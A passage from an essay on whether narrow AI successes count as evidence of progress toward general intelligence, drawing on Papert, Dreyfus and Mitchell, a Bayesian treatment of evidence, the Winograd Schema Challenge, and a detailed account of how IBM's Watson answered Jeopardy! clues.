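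Papert's comparison with aviation is a good answer to anyone who thinks a narrow success teaches nothing beyond itself. It doesn't fully answer Dreyfus, who wanted a reason to think researchers were going in the right direction. Aviation is a convenient example for Papert because the Wrights' successors wanted to do more of what the Wrights had begun, flying further and faster. People who wanted to go to the Moon could learn about control and materials from aviation, but they couldn't use wings to get there.

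Papert's third argument offers a reason to think that small programs could be progress towards general intelligence even if they look very unlike it. He believed that intelligence comes from knowledge and operations on that knowledge, rather than from some special faculty of the brain. If so, an intelligent system would have to be large, and nobody should expect much general intelligence from a program that one person had written in a few years. But this argument depends on Papert's theory of intelligence, which the successes of small programs could not establish. He also acknowledged that a program that does just one thing well is at best "more like an idiot ...".

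Later events count against both Dreyfus and Minsky. Dreyfus predicted that significant progress in areas such as natural language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort" from digital ones, but language models run on digital computers. However, these models are neural networks, which learn from examples, whereas Minsky's students were building hand-written stores of facts and rules when Dreyfus accused them of going the wrong way.

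### Mitchell's version

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is the belief that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". Mitchell argues that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the field is that much closer to general AI. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle they overlook is common sense.

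Mitchell gives three examples. Deep Blue was supposedly the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described Watson, which it was selling at the time, as "a first step into cognitive systems". She also reports that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was called a "step toward general intelligence", but her source for that phrase dates from 2019, so it was probably about an earlier model, GPT-2.

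Unlike Deep Blue and Watson, GPT-3 could switch to a different task without anyone retraining or reprogramming it. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, and GPT-3 would often continue with the French for it. The same model could then do a different task from a few examples of that one. When Mitchell's paper appeared, at least one reader objected that this ability, known as few-shot learning, was important enough for GPT-3 to count as a step towards general intelligence. The same reader agreed with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as video games, and tasks with little.

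The objection seems right but limited. By Goertzel's test for narrowness, GPT-3 was clearly less narrow than Watson. But whether it was a step towards general intelligence depends on whether more improvements of that kind would eventually get there, and few-shot learning alone couldn't settle that.

The continuum could also be one of ability, in which systems can handle anything from one task to nearly all tasks, with every degree in between, or one of method, in which people can get from one end to the other by continuing to do what they are doing now. The treetop and the Moon lie on a single scale of height, but the monkey still can't get to the Moon by climbing. So the comparison supports Dreyfus's doubts about method, but it doesn't support the claim that narrow and general intelligence are not on a single scale of ability.

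Mitchell has also put the point more cautiously. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, summarise her as arguing that there "may be significant differences" between a chess computer's intelligence and a person's, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This version is much easier to defend. If somebody claims that a success brings general intelligence closer, it is fair to reply that the success alone is weak evidence. Showing that no continuum exists would require an argument about the nature of general intelligence, such as the core AGI hypothesis tries to provide.

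There is some reason to think that a continuum exists. Papert mentioned the range from simple animals through children to educated adults. Human brains evolved by small changes from nervous systems that could do very little, so at least one series of small steps from narrow to general intelligence is possible. But engineers may not have found it, and it may not pass through chess.

### How much a success should change one's mind

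Both sides can state their views more exactly in terms of probability. A narrow success supports the claim that a path reaches general intelligence only so far as the success was likelier if the path does reach it than if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

new probability = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability, before the success, that the path reaches general intelligence. The probability of seeing the success is a if the path reaches it, and b if it doesn't.

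Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 lines of research would eventually reach general intelligence (p = 0.2). Suppose also that 90% of those 20 produce an impressive narrow success early on (a = 0.9), and that 70% of the other 80 do too (b = 0.7). Then 18 of the successes come from lines that would reach general intelligence and 56 from lines that wouldn't. Someone who knows only that a line has had an early success should put its chance of reaching general intelligence at 18 out of 74, or about 0.24, which is only slightly higher than 0.2.

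Now suppose a system unexpectedly does well on tasks nobody trained it for. Perhaps 60% of the good paths would produce such transfer at this stage (a = 0.6), but only 10% of the others (b = 0.1). Out of 100 cases, that gives 12 on good paths and 8 on the rest, so the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Transfer is stronger evidence than a plain success, even though good paths produce it less often, because the other paths rarely produce it.

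Arguments about any particular success are therefore mostly about b. Judging by history, b is usually high for success on a single task. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try, and Simon came to regard such rules as the core of human problem solving. But as Dreyfus noted, a later program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. A program could evidently prove the theorems whether or not heuristics were the way to general intelligence.

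The same thing happened with chess. Some people, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, had expected that winning at chess would require general intelligence. If they had been right, b would have been close to zero, and Deep Blue's victory would have been very strong evidence. It turned out that a machine could win by searching through possible moves and countermoves. Once people knew this, the victory was only weak evidence about general intelligence, though it was no less of an achievement in chess.

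Many reading benchmarks allow shortcuts, so even a program that can't really read is quite likely to get a high score on them. If a passage contains only one date, for instance, a program can answer a "when" question correctly by picking out the date, without understanding the rest. Mitchell points out that programs have beaten the human score on one reading benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and that journalists concluded that computers were getting better than people at reading.

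Roitblat (2025) explains in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a system can pass a test by a method that works only on that test or by one that works much more widely, and that the pass doesn't reveal which. Roitblat illustrates the difference between such methods with a puzzle. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and eventually report that they can't. Another method is to notice that each domino covers one black and one white square, and that the missing corners were the same colour. This leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them all.

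Trying every arrangement and using the argument about colours both give the right answer on an ordinary chessboard, so a right answer there doesn't show which method a system used. On a 100-by-100 board, trying every arrangement would take impossibly long, while the argument about colours works immediately. A quick and well-explained answer on the larger board would be good evidence that the system had the more general method, which is why transfer is much stronger evidence of progress than another success of the same kind.

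Roitblat concludes that current models cannot achieve general intelligence, because people still choose their problems, designs and training data. That doesn't follow from the point about tests, which implies only that passing a test can't show whether a system used a general method or a narrow one.

Transfer is strong evidence only if it is real. A language model may seem to do a new task when its training text contained thousands of examples of it. In that case, research that doesn't lead to general intelligence could easily produce the same result. If b is 0.4 instead of 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the probability rises only to about 0.27. Much of the disagreement about GPT-3's few-shot learning was in effect about whether b was closer to 0.1 or 0.4.

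People also start from different values of p. With the original figures for transfer, someone who began at 0.01 would rise to about 0.06, and someone who began at 0.5 would rise to about 0.86. They could agree about the evidence and still reach very different conclusions. The value of p also depends on what counts as the path. "Doing AI research and learning from the results" is much more likely to lead to general intelligence than "searching chess positions faster", which was never likely to. But a win at chess is almost no evidence that the broader path will succeed, since AI research would have produced some successes in any case. It is easy to defend the broad claim about AI research and then draw conclusions about the narrow one about chess search.

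A long run of successes is much stronger evidence than a single success if the successes are independent. Ten independent successes, each with the first set of figures (0.9 and 0.7), would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.76. But victories at draughts, chess and Go are not independent in the relevant sense. After the first, we already know that computers can do well at games with exact rules and complete information, so we should expect more such victories whether or not this research can lead to general intelligence. Ten successes on very different tasks would be more persuasive, particularly if a single system achieved them all.

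Papert complained that sceptics can always refuse to call a machine intelligent by demanding one more thing. If it plays chess, they can object that it didn't learn to play, or, if it did learn, that it learned under special conditions. The best protection against this is for everyone, including sceptics, to say beforehand how likely they think a result would be if each view were true, because it is very tempting to decide afterwards that a surprising success was to be expected all along.

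### Why narrowness is also weak evidence

The opposite inference, from "this system is narrow" to "its methods lead nowhere", fails for the same reason. Almost every early system is narrow, including those on paths that eventually lead to something general. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the first systems on a path are narrow 95% of the time if the path leads to general intelligence, and always if it doesn't. Learning that a system is narrow should then lower the probability that its path leads to general intelligence from 0.2 to about 0.19.

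Papert accused Dreyfus of something close to this mistake. The programs that Dreyfus called failures were very small experiments that had taken less effort than writing a new programming language. Papert argued that someone who thought general intelligence was extremely difficult should have expected them to fall short and drawn no large conclusion when they did.

Early expectations for the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, are a clear example of the first-step fallacy. After a demonstration in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to grow into a computer that could walk, talk, make copies of itself and be "conscious of its existence". In 1969 Minsky and Papert, who had defended narrow programs against Dreyfus the year before, published a book showing that perceptrons could solve only very limited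 kinds of problem. Mitchell says the book helped end the first period of optimism about AI.

Yet the perceptron was an early ancestor of the networks in today's language models. Researchers already knew that a network with several layers could solve harder problems, but, as Roitblat recounts, they had no method for training one. Backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error, made such training practical. The Navy had no good grounds for its predictions, but anyone who inferred from the perceptron's narrowness that neural networks were a dead end was also mistaken.

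### Stepping stones

Similarly, climbing trees like the monkey's had nothing to do with spaceflight at the time, but without it there might have been no landing on the Moon. Our ancestors were primates that lived in trees, and the grasping hands they evolved there were later useful for building rockets.

The AI researchers Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal. Vacuum tubes made the first electronic computers possible, but their inventors were not trying to build computers. If they had worked only on things that looked like computers, they would probably have made better mechanical calculators.

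In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots, each steered through a maze by a small neural network. A program repeatedly chose some robots, copied their networks with small random changes, and tested the copies. One version of the program favoured robots that finished close to the goal, while the other ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished far from where earlier robots had finished. The harder maze had dead ends very near the goal, so a robot on the correct route had to begin by moving away from it. Favouring closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, while favouring novelty solved it in 39.

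The dead ends are rather like Dreyfus's tree, because a robot in one of them has the best score so far and no way to improve it. If research on general intelligence is like the harder maze, a system's resemblance to a general intelligence is a poor guide to whether it will lead to one. Watson's ability to answer questions on almost any subject would be weak evidence that it is a step towards general intelligence, and the fact that a chess program seems to have nothing to do with common sense would be equally weak evidence that it is not.

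The obvious objection to Lehman and Stanley's argument is that it doesn't help anyone pick the right stepping stones in advance. Even if the right ones seldom resemble the goal, nearly all the wrong ones don't resemble it either. Searching for novelty worked in the maze because the walls limited where the robots could go, so they eventually ran out of useless places to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, the robots could keep finding new places outside forever, and the search for novelty usually failed too. AI research seems closer to the open maze, since there is no end of new programs one could write. Lehman and Stanley don't promise that any particular search will succeed. They recommend following what is new and interesting and seeing where it leads, which is reasonable advice for a whole field but doesn't much help a funder choose between two projects.

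Looking for transfer is a better way to choose between approaches, but it may identify a promising one only very late. The perceptron of 1958 showed none of the transfer that made GPT-3 interesting, so this test would have given researchers no reason to prefer it. Experts at the time had little other evidence. In a 1966 survey of the field, which Dreyfus quotes, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff judged the simulation of evolution to be "incomparably more promising than simulation of neural nets".

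## Question answering as one task and as a way of posing any task

How much a success should change anyone's mind depends on what the system succeeded at. This is unusually hard to specify for question answering, because the term covers both looking up the score of a baseball game and explaining why a bridge collapsed. The early systems did little more than look things up. But people can pose almost any intellectual problem as a question, so a system that could answer every question could do nearly anything that can be done in words.

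### Question answering as one task

BASEBALL, the program in Dreyfus's footnote about climbing trees, answered questions about one season of American League games. As Green, Wolf and colleagues explain in *Baseball* (1961), its data gave the month, day, place, teams and scores of each game. The program turned every question into a list of known and unknown items. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became:

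Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7

It then searched for games that matched the list and printed the missing place. Some questions took several searches. To find the number of days in July on which eight teams played, the program listed the teams that played on each day, counted them, and then counted the days with eight.

BASEBALL could answer millions of questions, but it could not answer why the Red Sox lost, because its data contained no reasons for results. Its designers also ruled out questions with more than one clause, questions containing words such as "not" or "most", and questions about sequences, such as whether a team had ever won six games in a row. They expected to lift many of these restrictions without much trouble. They were more worried about ambiguity, and knew of five possible meanings for "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?"

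Green and colleagues had tried to make the grammar and search routines general enough to work on other subjects, such as voting records. But the dictionary relied partly on small routines written for baseball. The entry for "beat", for example, labelled one team as the winner and the other as the loser. Each new subject would probably need its own routines, and they admitted they couldn't be sure they had built a general question answering program until they had tried it on another subject.

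LUNAR, a system from the early 1970s, answered geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes how a geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database called such rocks "TYPEAS". In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78% of questions correctly. It failed on 12% because of clerical slips, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and on 10% because of serious problems with the language. Users could phrase their questions however they liked, but they had to ask about things in the database, and the demonstration excluded comparisons.

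Woods had designed the method of interpreting questions to work with any database, and had already moved it from airline schedules to a database describing the program's own grammar. The method carried over to new subjects, but LUNAR could connect "high-alkali rocks" with "TYPEAS" only if a person had supplied the connection. To make it answer medical questions, somebody would have had to provide a medical database, add medical terms to its dictionary of about 3,500 words, and link the terms to the database.

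In 1999, the US Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) began a question answering track that removed the need for a special database by having systems find answers in a large collection of ordinary documents. According to the *Proceedings* (1999) published by NIST, the US standards institute that runs the conference, the track was the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. The questions could be about many subjects but were limited to factoid questions, which have short facts as answers. Systems returned passages of at most 50 or 250 characters.

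A typical system began by working out what kind of answer a question needed. The answer to "Who wrote the Declaration of Independence?" should be a person or an institution, so the system would look for passages that shared words with the question and pick out a name. IBM's entry sorted possible answers into about 20 classes. The entries from Xerox and AT&T each found the right short answer to about 45% of the questions.

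These systems could move from history to chemistry with little extra work, but not easily to another kind of question. Even "What metal ...?" was harder than "Who ...?", because the system needed to know which words are names of metals. The Xerox report listed this as a weakness. The systems could not have answered whether a plan was sensible, because the answer is not a name or a date already written down somewhere.

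### Question answering as a format

In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue that question answering is a format rather than a task. It is a way of presenting a problem to a machine, much as multiple choice is a way of presenting an exam. "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?" have almost nothing in common except that both are questions.

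They propose a test for whether a problem requires a system to understand questions. Replace every question with an identity number. If the problem stays essentially the same, understanding the questions was never part of it. Here are four examples:

- "What's the sentiment?", put to thousands of film reviews. The question is always the same, so the number 1 could stand for it every time. The system only has to sort reviews into positive and negative.
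- Questions about the standard facts on a Wikipedia page, such as a person's occupation. One number for each type of fact is enough. Rewording the questions makes little difference, because a system can memorise which wordings belong together.
- "When was [person] born?" This takes two numbers, one for the question and one for the person.
- "What colour is the cube to the left of the largest sphere?" This is like the questions in CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated questions about pictures of simple objects. Answering it takes several steps, and numbering such questions would change the problem a great deal.

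Suppose, for example, that a question has three parts, each with 20 possible values, which makes 8,000 questions in all. A system given only numbers would have to learn all 8,000 separately, whereas one given the words could learn the 60 values and how they combine. Gardner and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because one can keep adding blanks to a question like "When was [person] born?" until it resembles the one about the cube.

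By this test, BASEBALL had to understand questions, because its questions combined teams, places and dates in millions of ways, but it was still extremely narrow. The test also doesn't measure difficulty. "Is this proof correct?" could be question number 1 for every proof in mathematics, and answering it would be just as hard. So the test shows whether the wording of the questions matters, but not how general or capable a system is.

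A shared format does not make a system general either. In 2018, McCann and colleagues trained one system on ten varied tasks, all posed as questions. Gardner and colleagues report that this mostly gave worse results than training on each task separately.

### The claim that answering any question needs general intelligence

If people can pose any task as a question, a system that could answer any question could do any task that can be put into words. Researchers sometimes call such a problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would be as hard as creating general intelligence. The term imitates "NP-complete", which describes a family of problems where a fast method for any one would give fast methods for all the others. Computer scientists have proved this for NP-complete problems, but claims that a problem is AI-complete usually rest on the weaker ground that nobody can imagine solving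 it without general intelligence.

Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass for human in typed conversation, relies on a similar idea. The conversation is long, and the interrogator may ask about anything and follow up on any answer, so the machine's designers can't prepare a list of replies.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) agreed with Turing about judging machines by their behaviour, but they disliked his test because it requires deception. A machine that answers "How tall are you?" honestly reveals that it is a machine. The test also leaves plenty of room for evasion, and an interrogator's freedom to ask anything is of little use if the machine can avoid answering. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, convinced some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, mainly by encouraging them to keep talking. In the Loebner competition, a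 restricted version of Turing's test, judges had five minutes for each conversation and spent much of it on jokes and canned small talk.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge because he wanted a test that needed no expert judges and that nobody could pass by dodging the questions. Its name comes from an example in a 1972 thesis by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In one schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the system has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. It obviously means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", it means the suitcase.

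The swapped word was meant to defeat tricks. A program that always chose the first thing mentioned would get only one sentence in each pair right, so it would score 50%, the same as guessing. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that could be solved by word association, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because it was "going so fast". They thought the remaining sentences would require knowledge of the world, such as that large things don't fit into small ones. They argued that anything that passed would very probably be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

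At first the challenge looked as hard as its designers had hoped. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016 with 60 similar pronoun problems. The best scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, and did no better than chance on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first above-chance score on the original collection came only in 2018, at 57.1%.

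Language models then overcame the challenge within about a year. One way to use a language model is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare probabilities. The model should give "too big" a higher probability after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is" than after the same words ending in "the suitcase is". In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. In November another group reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a model they had trained further on problems of this kind. People score about 95%. Kocijan was then a graduate student, which fulfilled the computer scientist Ed Hovy's 2011 prediction about who would solve the challenge.

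### What the defeat showed

Davis and Morgenstern helped design the challenge, but after its defeat they joined Kocijan in concluding that it had never been an adequate test of common sense. Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one kind of problem without addressing the larger one. Kocijan and colleagues think the mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to interpret the sentences, a machine would have to use it too.

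The test has several flaws. For instance, 37 of its 273 sentences can be solved by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to "get it repaired", and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. But this flaw can't explain much of a 90% score, because a program that got all 37 right by association and guessed at the rest would score only about 57%.

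Another possibility is that the models had seen the sentences before. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) notes that one large collection of training text contains 58% of the original schemas. It tested for memorisation on WinoGrande, a later and much larger set of similar sentences, and found very little effect on scores. Rewording the sentences had a larger effect, lowering the score of Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, from 78% to 70%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost a bit more than a quarter of its advantage over chance.

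Someone who understood the sentences shouldn't be much affected by the rewording, so the drop is some evidence that the models had relied on superficial patterns. But some of it may come from a change in scoring. The rewording moved the blank to the end of each sentence, so Gevers and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves instead of the words after the blank. The model also kept most of its advantage, and stronger models started from higher scores. GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people.

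Similar doubts apply to textual entailment, an older kind of test that Levesque had hoped to improve on, in which the system decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7, a model that reasons before it answers, kept 87% of its above-chance score on one such test when the verbs were missing, and 34% when the nouns were missing. Evidently one can answer many of the questions without all of the words. But people can often guess the meaning of a sentence with no verbs, so the result is a better reason to distrust the test than to conclude that the model understands nothing.

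The sceptics' position is also open to criticism. In 2012 the designers called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the swapped word could settle who feared violence and who advocated it in Winograd's own example. When statistical models did well, two of the three designers decided that the test was weak, which is the kind of retreat that Papert complained about. They could instead have decided that the models had learned something about councils and demonstrators, since the score fits both explanations. Kocijan and colleagues themselves thought that such models would quite possibly solve schemas on subjects the collection didn't cover, which would be modest transfer.

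They suggested that a better test would have systems answer open-ended questions about long documents or carry out new tasks from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely, which nobody could have predicted or ruled out from the pronoun scores of 2019.

### Whether a narrow system could pass the Turing test

Watson's victory led the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong to doubt Turing's test as well. In *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that AI scientists of earlier decades would have expected *Jeopardy!* to require general intelligence, but Watson won without it. A narrow system "finely tuned to that task" might therefore pass the Turing test too. Armstrong also argues that a general intelligence might do badly at imitating an ordinary conversation, since some autistic people have impaired social skills but are clearly generally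 intelligent.

Whether Armstrong is right about narrow systems depends on what the interrogator asks and for how long. A polite stranger with five minutes would ask mostly predictable questions, which a team could tune a program to handle. But an interrogator with a whole day could invent a card game, explain the rules, play a few rounds and then change one of the rules. A machine that coped with this, and with whatever the interrogator thought of next, would be adapting to tasks its designers had not foreseen, so it would be strange to call it narrow just because the test was a conversation.

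The number of questions matters much less than the range they come from. Kocijan and colleagues calculate that 100 schemas are more than enough to distinguish a program that guesses from one that interprets pronouns as well as a person does, but say that 100 schemas barely cover most areas of common sense. A score of 90% on questions about one baseball season is good evidence that a system can answer other questions about that season, while the same score on questions from a determined interrogator who could have asked anything would be good evidence of general intelligence.

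## IBM's Watson: how it worked and what came of it

*Jeopardy!* clues cover a vast range of subjects, but nearly all ask for a short fact. IBM chose the show because it wanted a public challenge to rival Deep Blue's chess match, and because many businesses need to find answers in large collections of documents. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains what made the game difficult for a computer.

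A wrong answer costs money, so a contestant has to judge how likely an answer is to be right before buzzing in, usually within about three seconds. In the 74 games Ken Jennings won in a row in 2004, he got to answer 62% of the clues on average and was right on 92% of those. The clues are also often indirect. In the category "Rhyme Time", for example, one clue asks for the place where Pelé stores his ball, and the answer is "soccer locker".

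The answers were much more varied than in the TREC contests, where IBM's 1999 entry had sorted them into about 20 classes. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci's team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. The 200 most common words covered less than half of the clues, so writing rules only for the common types would have left out most of the clues.

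IBM and the show's producers agreed to exclude clues that used pictures or sound and clues that needed the host to explain a rule. In "Decode the Postal Codes", for instance, each clue is a word made up of two postal abbreviations, and contestants have to name the states, so "Vain" gives Virginia and Indiana. People who have never seen this category can play it after hearing one sentence of explanation. Goertzel's test for narrowness calls for just this kind of small change, but because of the exclusion nobody saw how Watson would handle it. Watson would probably have failed, since nothing in the published design could turn an instruction from the host into a new procedure.

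### One clue, step by step

DeepQA, the architecture behind Watson, used more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence. None of them had to be reliable by itself. The system scored many interpretations and answers, and chose between them only at the end.

The answer to the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" is Richard Nixon, whom President Gerald Ford pardoned. Ferrucci and colleagues use this clue only to explain how DeepQA scored evidence, but it is easy to see how the other steps would treat it.

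Before any game, the team collected encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works. A program then fetched related pages from the web, split them into short passages, and kept the most informative ones. Watson had to rely on this collection during play because it had no connection to the web.

The first step was question analysis. Several programs worked out the clue's grammar and looked for its "focus", the part that can be replaced with the answer to make a complete statement. The focus here is "He", which shows only that the answer is male. The analysis would also find a relation, namely that somebody pardoned this person on a certain date. If a clue had several parts, DeepQA could divide it. For a clue about which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States is farthest north, DeepQA could first look for the four countries and then for the northernmost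 of them.

In the next stage, candidate generation, DeepQA ran many searches and took possible answers from the results, including document titles and names in passages. For the pardon clue, it would find Nixon and Ford, and probably other people and places connected with the Watergate scandal. The aim was to miss as little as possible, because the system could not recover an answer it had failed to find at this stage. The team tuned the searches until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, whereas BASEBALL had answered every question that way.

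A "soft filter" then used quick tests to reduce several hundred candidates to about 100. One test estimated whether a candidate was the right type of thing, so it might filter out "Washington" for the pardon clue. Candidates that failed went straight to the final ranking without further investigation.

DeepQA searched again for each remaining candidate, this time requiring the candidate's name to appear. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs assessed such evidence. One counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest sequence that was similar in the clue and the passage, such as the date. These two scorers gave Nixon and Ford nearly identical scores because both names appeared in the same passage.

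A third scorer compared logical forms, which represent who did what to whom. In a simplified notation, where the first place is for the person who grants the pardon and the second for the person who receives it, they look like this:

Clue: pardon (?, He, September 8, 1974)

Passage: pardon (Ford, Nixon, September 8, 1974)

The clue asks for the person in the second place, the one pardoned, so Nixon fits, not Ford. Going by word order would have favored Ford, because the clue puts the pardoned person before the verb and the passage puts Ford there.

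Other scorers dealt with dates and places. For a clue about somebody who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A scorer that checked dates ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817. Another clue was about the country with the longest land border with Chile. Simple search favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often reported a border dispute, but geographical evidence and more reliable sources put Argentina first.

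DeepQA then merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", so that they would not compete with each other. Finally, it combined all the scores into one ranking. The team had used machine learning on clues with known answers to determine how much each score should count. The result was a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the top answer was right. Watson buzzed in if the confidence was high enough for the state of the game.

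Good confidence estimates matter as much as knowledge in this game. Suppose two systems can each answer 40 clues out of 100 correctly, and each attempts the 50 clues on which it is most confident. If the first system's confidence estimates are perfect, those 50 will include all 40 it can answer, and it will be right 80% of the time. If the second system's estimates are no better than chance, it will be right only 40% of the time on average.

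When DeepQA attempted 70% of clues, it got about 70% of those right by the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010. Answering a single clue took two hours on one processor in 2008, but by 2010 the system used 2,500 processor cores and took between three and five seconds. The team had run more than 5,500 experiments to make these improvements. Progress was slowing, because the remaining problems were either very hard or so specialised that solving them affected few clues.

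Ferrucci and colleagues report that no single algorithm dominated in Watson. Boris Katz, who had developed an earlier question answering system at MIT, recognised many of the techniques. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), he thought IBM had implemented them "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did", and that the most important part was Watson's ability to weigh candidate answers against each other. This closely matches the progress Kurzweil had predicted, in which engineers refine several methods and combine them in an intricate architecture. But it also fits Voss's complaint about external intelligence, since people had studied Watson's errors and decided what to add.

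### Moving between two kinds of question answering

When the project began, IBM already had a question answering system called PIQUANT. A team of four had worked on it for six years, and it ranked among the top three to five systems at TREC. Ferrucci's team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. They also tried OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, with very little adaptation. The table shows how often PIQUANT, OpenEphyra and an early version of DeepQA, not yet adapted to TREC, answered correctly when they had to answer every question.

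| System | TREC questions | *Jeopardy!* clues |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | about 33% | 13% |
| OpenEphyra | 45% | under 15% |
| DeepQA in 2008 | about 35% | over 50% |

The first two rows don't by themselves prove that skill at TREC failed to transfer. *Jeopardy!* clues are harder to interpret, so perhaps any system would have done worse on them. OpenEphyra could also search the live web for its TREC answers, and Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning would have helped both systems.

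That explanation doesn't fully account for the third row. If *Jeopardy!* were simply harder, a system that could answer half of its clues should have done better on TREC's plainer questions, as a human champion surely would, but DeepQA did worse. Each system did better on the kind of question its makers had worked on, although both kinds asked for short facts on a wide range of subjects. So a good part of each score must have come from fitting the system to a particular style of question, collection of documents, or both.

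Published methods didn't transfer easily either. The team spent many months programming algorithms from the research literature and adding them to the older design, with no significant effect on *Jeopardy!* or even on TREC questions. They found few results that others had reproduced outside the original setting. This gives some support to the claim that narrow research yields little of use elsewhere.

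The researchers then moved DeepQA back to TREC. In mid-2008 they added parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that recognised types of answer and found examples of them in text. They also retrained the final ranking on TREC questions to weight each score appropriately. After a few weeks' work, accuracy had risen from about 35% to over 60%, well above what either older system had achieved on the questions it was designed for. The older components were useful in an architecture that could determine when to rely on them.

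The team repeated the experiment in 2010. DeepQA now got 51% of the TREC questions right without adaptation and 67% with it, nearly matching its accuracy on *Jeopardy!*. The rise from 35% to 51% without adaptation is the more interesting result, because the team had been working mainly to win a quiz show and their improvements carried over to questions in another style. The benefit of adapting the system by hand also shrank, from more than 25 percentage points to 16.

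By Goertzel's test, then, DeepQA was becoming slightly less narrow. This counts against the strong claim that improving a narrow system adds nothing to its ability to adapt. But it is a single experiment, and the change was small. The 2010 system could answer two styles of factoid question, which is little evidence about whether more work of the same kind would enable it to answer questions whose answers aren't already written down, let alone do something other than answer questions.

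### The match and the "Toronto" answer

The version of Watson that beat Jennings and Brad Rutter in 2011 filled ten racks with 90 servers, according to IBM. Its winning margin of more than $50,000 exaggerates how much better it was at answering questions. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reports that it could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high. The human players tried to anticipate the light that allowed them to buzz, but buzzing too early locked them out for about a quarter of a second. In one round Watson buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. Jennings and Rutter may have known many of those answers too. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that one or two games would be too few to measure how well the system answered questions. Their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence of its ability than the match.

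Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both human players correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

Ferrucci explained that category names on the show only weakly suggest the type of answer. He told Markoff that many clues under titles like "U.S. Cities" have countries, European cities or mayors as answers. DeepQA had therefore given the category little weight, which was a sensible policy on average. According to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, he said the system would have given American cities more weight if the clue itself had mentioned a "U.S. city". There are also several American towns called Toronto, and the Canadian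 city has a baseball team in the American League.

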